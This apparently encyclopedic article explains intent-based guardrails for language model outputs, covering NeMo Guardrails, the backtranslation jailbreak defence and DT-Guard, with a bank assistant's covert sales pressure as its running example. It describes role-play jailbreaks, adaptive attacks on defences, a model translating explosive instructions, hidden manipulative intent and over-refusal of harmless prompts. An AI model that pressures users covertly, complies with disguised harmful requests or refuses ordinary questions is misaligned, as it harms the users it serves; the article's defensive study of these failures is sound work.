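# Intent-based compliance checking of language model outputs

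## What the intent of a response is and how a check uses it

An intent-based compliance check uses the purpose of a language model's output, rather than its words or subject, to decide whether the output breaks a set of written rules. A company that offers customers a language model usually writes these rules, called the policy, to define what the model may and may not tell them. A customer types a prompt and the model returns a response. A separate program, the guardrail, reads the prompt, the response or both, and can block them. Some guardrails are small models trained for this one task. Others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models that receive the policy and the text and return a verdict.

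Many guardrails sort text by topic, which is a poor guide when the same topic can serve different purposes. In their paper on *DT-Guard*, a guardrail built at Ant Group, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) observe that requests on one sensitive topic may come from a student, someone defending a system or someone attacking it. Much of the research on intent likewise concerns requests, but responses also have purposes, which can differ from those of the person who asked.

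### An answer about savings

Suppose a customer asks a bank's language model assistant whether to move some savings. The assistant answers that many customers of the same age have already switched to the bank's own fund, and that places are limited this month. Under the bank's policy, the assistant may describe the bank's products but may not pressure customers to buy them.

A keyword filter compares the answer with a list of phrases, such as "guaranteed return", "risk-free" and "buy now", but the answer contains none of them. The bank could add "limited" to the list, but the filter would also block every correct statement that an account allows a limited number of withdrawals. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found the same problem in *Unknown Unknowns*, a study of covert purposes in model responses, even with classifiers that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a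 text's content. These classifiers often flagged harmless responses that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

A topic filter does no better. *DynaGuard* (2025) lists the fourteen standard categories of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, which range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. No category names pressure to buy, and the closest to the bank's case is "Specialized Advice". The policy allows a plain account of the fund's charges but not the answer. The filter would block both texts if an operator read "Specialized Advice" as covering all talk of investments, and would allow both otherwise.

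A check of purpose starts with what the answer contributes to the customer's decision. The answer leaves out the fund's charges, its returns and the chance of a loss, which all bear on the question. Instead, it cites what other people do and a shortage of places. A reader can reasonably conclude that the answer serves to get the customer into the fund quickly. Srivastav and colleagues classify appeals to what most people do as simulated consensus, covert promotion as commercial manipulation, and urgency as a form of emotional manipulation.

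The verdict is open to dispute, because if the fund really does close to new money at the end of the month, the customer would want to know, and the remark about places is partly information. An answer saying that the fund charges 0.4 per cent a year, that its value can fall and that applications close on 31 October also contains a deadline, but few readers would call it pressure. The check therefore has to consider the deadline together with the rest of the response, and sometimes it needs a fact about the fund that is in neither the prompt nor the response.

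### Three senses of intent

The customer wants to know whether to move the savings. This is the user intent, and *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "intent" in this sense. Its annotators read a prompt and wrote one sentence on what the prompt's author was trying to achieve. This is useful because surface wording can mislead. A malicious request can be hidden inside a story or a role-play, and a harmless one can contain alarming words.

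In the bank's case, the user's intent is harmless, but that doesn't show whether the answer is acceptable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guardrail for responses, therefore labels the response itself instead of carrying over a label from the prompt. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a response that refuses it or explains how fire investigators work may be safe. An innocent request can also lead to a harmful answer if the model supplies too much information. *StepGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In one of its case studies, the context contains malicious intent but the agent's actions are safe, and the guardrail predicts separate labels for the behaviour and the source of the risk.

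Other systems use "intent" more loosely. In DT-Guard's training data, the intent label "Normal" covers both benign user intent and safe responses, so its meaning depends on the kind of sample. To interpret an accuracy figure for "intent", readers need to know whether the annotators were labelling user intent or the safety of responses.

The intent of a response is separate from any goal the model itself may have. The customer could read the same words because the bank's marketing department instructed the assistant to promote the fund, because training rewarded answers that led to sales, or because the model reproduced the phrasing of sales brochures, with no lasting tendency to steer anyone. Srivastav and colleagues allow for both accidental and deliberate origins in their account of hidden intentions.

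The response intent is the purpose that a reader can reasonably attribute to the response in its context, whether or not the model has goals of its own. If the response serves a purpose without disclosing it, that purpose is a hidden intention. The bank's answer has one if it passes for neutral advice.

### What is said, what is done and what results

J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, based on his 1955 Harvard lectures, distinguishes three acts that a speaker performs. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, urging or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or deterring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) illustrates the difference between the last two with a warning that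 the ice is thin, which may persuade one listener to keep off and encourage another to take the risk.

In the bank's answer, the locutionary act is the statement that many customers have switched and that places are limited. The illocutionary act, on the reading above, is urging the customer to switch soon. The perlocutionary act is the answer's effect on the customer, who may move the savings, or may take offence and move them to a competitor.

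The bank's ban on pressure concerns the illocutionary act. Austin points out that one can settle whether somebody was arguing without asking whether he convinced anyone, and the same holds for pressing a customer. This matters for a guardrail, which has to reach its verdict before the customer has read anything. (A rival approach judges a response by its possible effects, and so works on the perlocutionary side.)

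Research on manipulation gives some reason to separate what a response attempts from its effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. In their nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's responses did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. A bank that counted only sales could therefore miss a good deal of pressure, and it would learn little about sales by counting pressure alone. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, which seems to bring the model's own goals back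 in, but they count cues in the text.

The same sentence can perform different illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Likewise, the bank's remark about other customers would have been a direct reply if the customer had asked how popular the fund was. A check that reads the response without the prompt will therefore misjudge some cases that a person would find easy.

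Austin's scheme fits covert purposes less well than open ones. His rough test for an illocutionary act is whether the speaker could make it explicit. Warning passes because people say "I warn you that", but convincing fails because they do not say "I convince you that". Insinuation troubled him because it seems to rest on convention, as warning does, yet nobody says "I insinuate". Disguised pressure resembles insinuation in this respect, since an assistant that announced it was pressing the customer to buy would lose much of the effect.

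### A definition that needs a second run

Determining whether the model had a goal requires a different method. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a counterfactual. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would not want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. A guarantee of the money would remove his reason for the fire, but a guarantee that the car would burn would not. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

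The formal version compares strategies, meaning rules for choosing actions. Let π be the strategy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and U the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. The agent intends the outcome Y if some alternative satisfies

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where E is the expected value and the subscript on the right means that Y keeps the value it has under π. A further condition requires the set of fixed outcomes, and the set of circumstances in which they stay fixed, to contain nothing superfluous, which keeps side effects out.

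Ward and colleagues' running example is a recommender system that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Users watch anything that is addictive or in their preferred genre, so showing addictive content earns 1 and always showing the wrong genre earns 0. If watching were guaranteed, showing the wrong genre would also earn 1, so the inequality holds and the recommender counts as intending that people watch.

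When a system's utility is unknown, Ward and colleagues replace the inequality with an experiment. The observer fixes the outcome, runs the system again and looks for a change in behaviour. This behavioural definition matches the utility-based definition if the system always chooses the best strategy and departs from its usual strategy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a prompt in which a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help.

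An auditor could test the bank's assistant the same way by adding to the prompt that the customer has already moved the savings into the fund. If the assistant then stops mentioning other customers and scarce places, that is some evidence of a goal. But almost any change to a prompt alters the response somewhat, so the evidence would be stronger if the assistant still mentioned them after a different addition, such as that the customer has just opened an account elsewhere.

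One of the GPT-4 trials shows how the inference can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user bomb-making. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the word appeared, or that the word may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The definition also assumes a system that adapts reliably to changes in its environment, and they leave open how far language models fit that description.

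A text classifier receives one prompt and one response, and it cannot change the prompt and run the assistant again, so it cannot determine the model's own goal. It can estimate the user intent from the prompt, although two people may type the same words for different reasons. It can properly identify the response intent, because the evidence is the text in its context, which human readers can also examine and use to dispute the classifier's result.

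### The check in four steps

An intent check extracts the purpose of a response, finds the rules that apply, scores the purpose against them and determines what happens to the response.

To extract the intent, a model reads the prompt and the response and writes a sentence such as "The response presses the customer to move savings into the bank's fund this month by citing other customers and scarce places." The most common danger is probably a description that is too bland. "The response informs the customer about a savings option" is also true of this response, but a response described that way will pass the check. The model may also describe what the customer wants instead of what the response does.

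Ferrao and colleagues measured a related error in descriptions of the intent behind requests. They compared descriptions by cosine similarity, which measures how close the numerical representations of two texts are, with 1 being the closest. Human descriptions of the same difficult prompt had a mean similarity of 0.62 with one another, while descriptions written by the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.50 with the human ones. The model's descriptions therefore drift from the human ones, but we can't tell from this figure how often the lost detail would have changed a verdict.

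Finding the rules that apply is easy when a policy has two rules and harder when it has two hundred. It is impossible when the guardrail has a fixed list of categories that doesn't include the operator's rule. Newer systems accept rules at runtime. The Llama Guard prompt in *DynaGuard* has a fifteenth category, policy violations, where operators can insert their own text. *SingGuard* (2026), a guardrail for text and images, replaces its default categories with whatever rule set it receives and judges the response in the context of the user's query. Both of the bank's rules apply to the savings answer, since it describes a product and presses the customer to buy it. A check that retrieves only the permission will pass the answer. Retrieval also can't help if the needed rule doesn't exist. If the bank had forbidden only false statements, a true but pushy answer would comply.

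The scoring step compares the extracted purpose with each rule and returns a yes or no, a grade, or a probability on which the operator can set a threshold. A scorer may apply the word "pressure" so broadly that any recommendation counts, or so narrowly that only an explicit demand does. It may also have to guess whether a claim that places are limited is true.

The last step is to deliver the response, block it, ask the model for another, or pass the case to an employee. A sound score can still lead to a poor decision if the threshold is badly set. A strict threshold denies customers answers to ordinary questions, which Liu and colleagues call over-refusal, and a lax one lets through responses that pressure them. For the bank, a rewrite may take the least extra work, because the customer's question deserves an answer anyway.

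DT-Guard uses a shorter sequence of intent, category and safety for both prompts and responses. Its category step roughly corresponds to finding the rule, and its safety label combines the score with much of the decision. Its intent is one of three labels, which is quick to produce but gives an auditor little to inspect. Stating the intent in a sentence takes longer but, as Ferrao and colleagues argue for requests, lets an auditor tell whether a model misread the purpose, misjudged the harm, or reached the right label for the wrong reason. This is useful because errors accumulate across steps. If extraction, rule-finding and scoring each succeed 95 times in 100, independently of one another, all three succeed about 86 times in 100.

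### How engineers train and measure a check

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, but engineers who want a smaller or more reliable model train one. Three training methods are common. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct examples, raising the probability it gives to each next token (roughly, a word) of the correct output. Preference learning uses pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. One reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several outputs for the same prompt. With any of these methods, the training examples may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.

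Engineers measure the result by comparing the check's verdicts with labels from human annotators. Suppose the bank tests its check on 1,000 responses and annotators find 100 of them in violation.

| | Violates the policy | Complies with the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Check passes it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that violate the policy, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violating responses that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. The check wrongly flags 40 of the 900 compliant responses, a false positive rate of about 4.4 per cent, and misses 20 of the 100 violating ones, a false negative rate of 20 per cent. Prevalence, the share of all responses that violate the policy, is 10 per cent in this test.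 If prevalence falls and the two error rates stay the same, precision falls too.

Accuracy would make this check look better than it is. The check is right 940 times in 1,000, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 900 times. F1 avoids this problem, but it depends on which class counts as positive. Ferrao and colleagues report F1 with "harmful" as the positive class, which corresponds to the 0.73 above. If the bank had treated compliance as the positive class, the same table would yield an F1 of 0.97.

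All of these figures depend on treating the annotators' labels as correct, but annotators disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. If p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ferrao and colleagues asked two people to judge, for 100 samples, whether a model's description of a user's intent was faithful to the human description. The two agreed on 80 per cent of the samples, with a kappa of 0.597. An LLM judge agreed with one of them, a domain expert, on 74 per cent, with a kappa of 0.480. In both comparisons, the pair would have agreed on about half the samples by chance, so 74 per cent agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

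## Early methods that name the purpose before writing or infer the request afterwards

The four-step check starts from a finished response. Two earlier methods handle purpose differently. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from 2023, sets the purpose of a response before the model writes it. The backtranslation defence, which four UCLA researchers proposed in 2024, infers the request from the finished response. Neither method examines the purpose of the finished response itself, so both would have trouble with the bank's answer about savings.

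### Declaring the purpose first

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source program that sits between the user and the language model. A developer writes rules for the conversation in a small language called Colang, and the program uses them to decide what kind of response the model should give. The rules refer to each message by its canonical form, a short English phrase that stands for the message's meaning. "Should I move my savings?" and "Is your fund better than a savings account?" could share the canonical form "ask about moving savings". *Core Colang Concepts*, a guide in NVIDIA's current documentation, equates the canonical forms of user messages with intents, except that the model may also create forms the developer didn't list.

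For the bank, a developer could write the following.

```
define user ask about moving savings
  "Should I move my savings?"
  "Is your fund better than a savings account?"
  "Where should I keep my money?"

define flow savings question
  user ask about moving savings
  # Give the charges, past returns and risk of loss. Do not press the customer.
  bot describe fund neutrally
```

The first block gives examples of one user intent. The second is a flow, which sets what happens next when a customer expresses that intent. According to NVIDIA's *Bot Message Instructions*, the program in this version of Colang passes the line that begins with # to the model as an instruction, although the line looks like a programmer's comment.

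When a customer sends a message, the program searches a database for the five most similar example messages. It puts them into a prompt, each with its canonical form, and the model completes the prompt with a canonical form for the new message. The distinctions between forms can be fine. In a sample prompt for an assistant that answers questions about American employment statistics, a question about the unemployment rate counts as "ask about headline numbers", while a question about the number of long-term unemployed counts as "ask about household survey data". The new message asks how many people were unemployed in March, and a person might be unsure which form to give it.

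The program then looks for a flow that begins with the chosen canonical form. If it finds one, the flow supplies the next step, which the toolkit calls the bot intent. In the bank's flow, the bot intent is "describe fund neutrally". If no flow matches, the model proposes a next step itself. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose developer wrote a flow only for bus tickets. When a user wants a flight, the assistant should produce a similar flow.

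In the last step, if the developer has stored a response for the bot intent, the program sends it word for word. Otherwise the model writes a response to fit the intent.

Compliance therefore depends partly on which bot intents the developer allows. The bank's compliance staff can read the flow before any customer types anything and see that it contains no step for pressing people to buy. They can also approve the exact wording of a message if its text is fixed, but if the text is generated, they have approved only the name of its intent.

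### How often the program picks the right intent

Rebedea and colleagues tested the first two stages on 231 messages, covering 77 intents, from a public collection of customers' questions to a bank. The results cover the intent of requests and the plan for a response, not the response text. An exact match means the model produced the expected phrase. A near match also accepts a different phrase if its measured similarity in meaning is at least 0.6.

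| Model, and example messages stored per intent | User intent, exact | User intent, near | Next step, exact | Next step, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, all | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| text-davinci-003, three | 0.65 | not reported | 0.73 | not reported |
| text-davinci-003, one | 0.50 | not reported | 0.63 | not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| llama2-13b-chat, all | 0.76 | not reported | 0.78 | not reported |
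| falcon-7b-instruct, all | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With one stored example per intent instead of all of them, text-davinci-003's score fell from 0.77 to 0.50. This fits the assessment in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), a review of such tools, that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples. The exact-match score of gpt-3.5-turbo was low because the model tended to word its canonical forms in its own way. More than half of its apparent errors disappeared when near matches were counted as correct.

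Next steps came out right more often than user intents. For text-davinci-003 the exact scores differ by six points, so in at least six per cent of cases the model chose the right next step after naming the user intent differently from the developer. Even so, its best score leaves about one message in six with the wrong next step. In the bank's case, a savings question that the model files under some other intent never reaches the flow that rules out pressure. (With 231 messages, a score near 0.8 also has a margin of about five points either way.)

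On a second collection, of everyday small talk, text-davinci-003 scored 0.89 for user intents, 0.90 for next steps and 0.91 for the final message. Rebedea and colleagues had written bot messages in advance for the small talk, so the last score mainly measures how often the system produced the right stored message, rather than whether responses carry out their declared intents. For the banking questions, they had no stored messages and reported no score for the final text.

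### Why the text may not carry out the declared intent

A bot intent is an instruction to a language model, and language models follow instructions imperfectly. In a mild example from NVIDIA's documentation, the sample instruction is to give a very formal greeting and introduce the assistant. The sample response begins "Hello there! I'm an AI assistant", which introduces the assistant but which few people would call very formal.

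Under the intent "describe fund neutrally", the bank's model could also write that many customers of the same age have already switched. None of the three stages compares the finished text with the intent it was supposed to follow. The toolkit records each message in a conversation with its canonical form, so "bot describe fund neutrally" would appear directly above the sales talk. An auditor who read only the canonical forms would miss the sales talk.

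The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also adds some variation. Rebedea and colleagues set it to zero for the intents and next steps but to 0.7 or 1 for the response, so two customers with the same question and the same bot intent can get rather different texts.

The toolkit does include a separate check on finished responses. The 2023 version gives a language model the response and the question "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" The question doesn't include the bot intent, the customer's prompt or the operator's policy. The bank's answer would probably pass, since pressuring a customer to buy a fund is legal and not clearly harmful.

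Rebedea and colleagues found that checking responses as well as prompts helped block plainly harmful material. They used 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. On its own, text-davinci-003 declined to answer 24 per cent of the harmful ones. A check on prompts raised the share blocked to 87 per cent. Adding a check on responses raised it to 97 per cent, but also raised the share of helpful prompts blocked from 3 to 5 per cent. Only the prompts were labelled as harmful or helpful, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the program recognises a bad response to a harmless question.

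Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety. They put its cost and delay at about three times those of an ordinary response when the model has to do all three stages. The delay arises because each stage must finish before the next begins.

### NeMo Guardrails in 2026

NVIDIA's documentation still describes the three stages, now with gpt-4o-mini as the example model. A greeting with a stored response takes one model call, and a question that no flow covers takes three. Developers can also request all three outputs in a single call. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes a setting that names the user intent by taking the closest stored example, without calling the model. The code also still has bot intents, since NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, a reference page for programmers, lists a function that reads them from a model's output. In the second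 version of Colang, user and bot messages are small flows, as NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* explains.

Much of the newer work, however, concerns checks on prompts and responses. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 introduced an optional engine that runs trained checks for unsafe content, topic and jailbreaks in parallel. If a developer's configuration contains flows that this engine cannot handle, the program uses the older engine instead. In version 0.24.0, according to the *Release Notes*, a check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text. NVIDIA also offers a separate topic-control model as an alternative to writing flows. At least one earlier release did not support flows with advanced reasoning models, according to its *Release Notes*.

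NVIDIA now presents the toolkit on its developer page mainly as a way to coordinate such checks, with Colang flows as one part. A bank could still use the flow above in 2026, but would probably add a trained guardrail after it.

### Inferring the request from the response

The backtranslation defence deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it will answer. An attacker can rewrite the prompt at will but controls the response only indirectly. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore infer the request from the response.

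1. The target model, which is the one under protection, answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal and the procedure ends.
2. A second model reads the response, without the prompt, and guesses what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful request if several are possible.
3. The target model receives the guessed request as though a user had typed it.
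4. If the target model refuses the guessed request, the user gets the standard refusal instead of the original response. If it answers, the user gets the original response unchanged.

In one example, a prompt hides a request for a plan to steal from a charity inside a role-play, and GPT-3.5-turbo writes the plan. The second model infers the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the plan, and GPT-3.5-turbo refuses that request. The inferred request omits the charity, but that doesn't matter here because it only has to keep enough of the original request to trigger a refusal.

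The second model sometimes guesses a request that has little to do with the response. If the target model then refuses the bad guess, a user with an innocent question loses a good answer. Wang and colleagues added a test between the second and third steps to limit this. Let S′ be the guessed request and O the original response, with tokens O₁, O₂ and so on. The test computes

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_M(O_i \mid S', O_1, \dots, O_{i-1})$$

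where P_M is the probability that the target model gives to each token of the response, given the guessed request and the tokens before it. N is 150, so only the opening of the response counts. A high value means that the guessed request would readily have led to this response. If the value is below −2.0, the procedure discards the guess and delivers the original response. With natural logarithms, that threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token.

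Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds on Vicuna-13B, an open model with relatively weak safety training. GPT-4 graded the quality of the model's responses to a standard set of 80 harmless prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Without a defence, the average was 6.80. Backtranslation without the likelihood test reduced it to 6.11, and adding the test with a threshold of −2.0 raised it to 6.34. The defence stopped 94 per cent of attacks in both cases. A threshold of −1.0, which discards more guesses, raised the average only to 6.40 and reduced the share of attacks stopped to 90 per cent.

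The test needs the target model's token probabilities. Wang and colleagues had these for the open models but not for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they ran the defence on that model without the test.

### Results and cost

The main experiments used 50 harmful requests and several families of automated attack, and measured how often the defence kept the target model from fulfilling the requests. On Vicuna-13B, 4 to 8 per cent of attacks failed with no defence. With backtranslation, 94 to 98 per cent failed, provided that the attacker had prepared the prompts against the undefended model.

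An attacker who could try prompts on the defended system did much better. Against such attackers, the defence stopped 56 per cent of attacks on Vicuna-13B, 76 per cent on GPT-3.5-turbo and 94 per cent on Llama-2-13B. The three main rival defences stopped much smaller shares on Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and none stopped more than 6 per cent on Vicuna-13B.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well every defence in the comparison worked. For most of the attacks, GPT-4 graded each response for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and a defence counted as successful unless the grade was 10, so even a response graded 9 was a success.

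One of the rival defences resembles an ordinary LLM judge in that it asks the target model to grade the harmfulness of its own response. On GPT-3.5-turbo, it stopped 66 per cent of attacks prepared on the undefended model, while backtranslation stopped 88 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that the model already refuses harmful requests well, but that grading a response takes an additional skill. The smaller models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B, clearly lacked that skill, since they graded most harmless material as unethical or illegal. The comparison is weaker evidence about guardrails trained specifically to grade responses.

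Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which placed a single worked example in the prompt to show the model how to refuse. On GPT-3.5-turbo it outperformed backtranslation, stopping 98 per cent of attacks compared with 88 per cent in one setting, and 80 per cent compared with 76 per cent when the attacker could probe the defended system. It was much weaker on Vicuna-13B.

The defence adds two model calls to each response that is not already a refusal, one for the guess and one for the second answer. On Vicuna-13B, the average time for a harmless prompt rose from 41.6 to 86.9 seconds. The second answer only has to show whether the model refuses, so Wang and colleagues also tried stopping it after 20 tokens. That reduced the time to 49.9 seconds, and the share of attacks stopped in that experiment fell only from 98 to 96 per cent.

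Another drawback is that the defence wrongly refuses some harmless prompts, though the paper reports quality grades rather than a false positive rate. A user of the defended system receives either the original response or a refusal, so the fall in grade from 6.80 to 6.34 on Vicuna-13B should come mostly from refusals. If a refusal gets a grade of 1 and an ordinary response 6.8, the defence refused about 8 per cent of harmless prompts. On GPT-3.5-turbo the grade fell much less, from 8.71 to 8.60.

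Some wrong refusals come simply from keyword matching. The method was designed to look past surface wording, but at two of its four steps it decides whether a response is a refusal by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The list also contains "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!", so a factual answer about illegal logging would count as a refusal in the first step, and the user would never see it.

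### When a response fits several requests

Suppose a response lists the cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. A parent who wants to store them safely could have asked for it, and so could someone who wants to make the gas. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each request:

$$P(\text{request} \mid \text{response}) \propto P(\text{response} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{request})$$

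The likelihood test uses only the first factor on the right, how well a request explains the response. Both requests may explain the list equally well, so both would pass. The second factor is how common each request is, and the instruction to choose the most harmful request does not account for it. If 99 of every 100 people who receive this list want to avoid the gas, and the target model refuses the harmful version of the request, the defence blocks the response for all 100.

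Without that instruction, the second model would more often infer the ordinary request, and the defence would deliver the list to the hundredth person as well. The response alone can't distinguish these people, because they all received the same text. The prompt might, but the defence is hard to fool precisely because the second model isn't given the prompt.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The target model must already refuse harmful requests when they are stated plainly, which rules out models without safety training. The second model may fail to recognise the harmful request. Attacks that encipher text may also defeat the method.

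PandaGuard, a collection of ready-made attacks and defences, includes a version of the defence, so researchers can still run it as a comparison. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate* keeps the default threshold of −2.0. Its inclusion there is not evidence that any company uses the defence in a product. The published figures are for models from 2023. The share of attacks stopped depends on how reliably the target model refuses, so it could be quite different with the models of 2026.

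### A declared purpose and a recovered one

Backtranslation would most likely turn the bank's answer about savings into the request "Should I move my savings into the bank's fund?" The assistant would answer that question, so the customer would receive the original text, including its mentions of other customers and scarce places. The defence misses this pressure because it infers what the user wanted, and the customer never asked to be pressured. It also cannot check an answer against a written policy, because its only standard is what the target model refuses.

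The bank could adapt the method by having the second model infer an instruction that a salesperson might have followed in writing the answer. A plausible one is "Get the customer to switch this month", which the assistant might refuse if its own instructions contained the ban on pressure. Wang and colleagues did not test anything like this.

The two methods could also work together. NeMo Guardrails produces a declared purpose but never compares it with the text, and a second model could infer the text's purpose for that comparison. If the declared purpose is "describe fund neutrally" and the inferred purpose is "press the customer to switch this month", the program has grounds to block the response, even though no rule mentions scarce places. The comparison would catch only departures from the declared purpose. If the marketing department had written a flow with the step "bot create urgency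 about fund", the two purposes would agree, but the response would still break the bank's policy.

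## DT-Guard, a classifier trained to label intent before safety

DT-Guard, which researchers at Ant Group described in July 2026, labels the intent of a finished text and then gives a safety verdict. NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, declares a purpose before the response exists, and backtranslation infers what the user wanted. For a bank that wants to catch sales pressure, labelling the finished answer seems closer to the task. In the experiments, however, the intent label improved verdicts slightly on prompts and hardly at all on responses. The definitions of the labels probably explain much of this difference.

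### Three labels in a fixed order

Liu and colleagues built DT-Guard on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, and trained it to write an intent, a risk category and a safety level, in that order. The intent is Normal, Risky or Attack. For prompts, these labels are supposed to separate ordinary use, risky exploration and attacks, which can all use similar wording. For responses, Normal means safe and Risky means unsafe.

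A language model writes from left to right, so each label can influence the next. For a text x, the probability of an intent i, a category c and a safety level s is

$$P(i, c, s \mid x) = P(i \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, i)\; P(s \mid x, i, c)$$

If a user asks how to get into a locked phone, the model is less likely to give a verdict of "safe" after writing "Attack" than after writing "Normal". The intent label may also help during training because it gives the model a hint about why a text is harmful, not only that it is. But a wrong intent label makes errors in the later labels more likely.

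### The data and its labels

The training data contains 811,897 samples, of which 361,460 (about 45 per cent) are responses. Besides the three labels, it includes written reasoning that goes from the intent to the category to the verdict. Liu and colleagues labelled the samples automatically, settled the labels by vote and had experts check them.

Voting works well when labellers make errors independently. If three such labellers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But language models learn from similar texts and tend to make similar mistakes. If they all mistake brisk sales talk for ordinary advice, the vote will be unanimous and wrong, and only the expert check can correct it.

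Alibaba also used votes among language models to label data for Qwen3Guard, a rival guardrail. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an F1 above 0.9 for these safety labels against human labels, which is good for automatic labels but still leaves many errors in a dataset of this size.

Random errors in training labels may do less damage than expected. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) randomly corrupted 30 per cent of a small classifier's training labels, and the classifier's average F1 fell only from 0.830 to 0.806. Systematic errors are probably worse, since a model can learn them as a pattern.

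### Sorting samples by three trial outputs

Training has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on the labelled data. The later stages concentrate on samples that the model still gets wrong at least some of the time. To find these samples, Liu and colleagues have the model produce three outputs for each sample and compare them with the correct label.

| Three outputs | Group | Further training |
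|---|---|---|
| All correct | Mastered | None aimed at these samples |
| All wrong | Failed | More supervised fine-tuning, in which these samples appear more often |
| Some correct, some wrong | Unstable | Preference learning on pairs of correct and wrong outputs |

Repeating a mastered sample teaches the model little. A failed sample needs a worked answer, because none of the model's own outputs was right. With an unstable sample, the model can already produce the right answer but doesn't do so reliably, and preference learning addresses exactly that. The method is DPO, which minimises

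$$L = -E\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Here y⁺ is the correct output and y⁻ the wrong one. r(y) compares the probability of an output under the model in training, p_θ, with its probability under a fixed reference model, p_ref. E is the average over all pairs, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. If the two models start out identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the correct output and halves that of the wrong one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

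This loss depends only on how the two outputs compare, so it needs one correct output and one incorrect one. For a failed sample, engineers could write the correct output themselves and pair it with one of the model's errors, but Liu and colleagues prefer supervised training because the model has produced no correct output to reinforce.

Three outputs per sample sort the samples only roughly. If the model gets a sample right 80 per cent of the time, there is about a 51 per cent chance that all three outputs will be correct, in which case the sample will count as mastered and receive no further attention. Generating more outputs per sample would miss fewer such samples but require more computation.

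### Reasoning in training but not in use

DT-Guard is trained on written reasoning, but in use it writes only the three labels, because a guardrail that checks every message delays the conversation while it writes. Na estimates that a guardrail that reasons in about a hundred tokens costs roughly a hundred times as much to run as a small classifier that gives its verdict in one step.

Practice in explaining hard cases is meant to improve the model's labels even when it no longer writes the explanations. Liu and colleagues tested this by training several versions of the model and having each write only labels in the test. The figures are average F1 scores on ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses.

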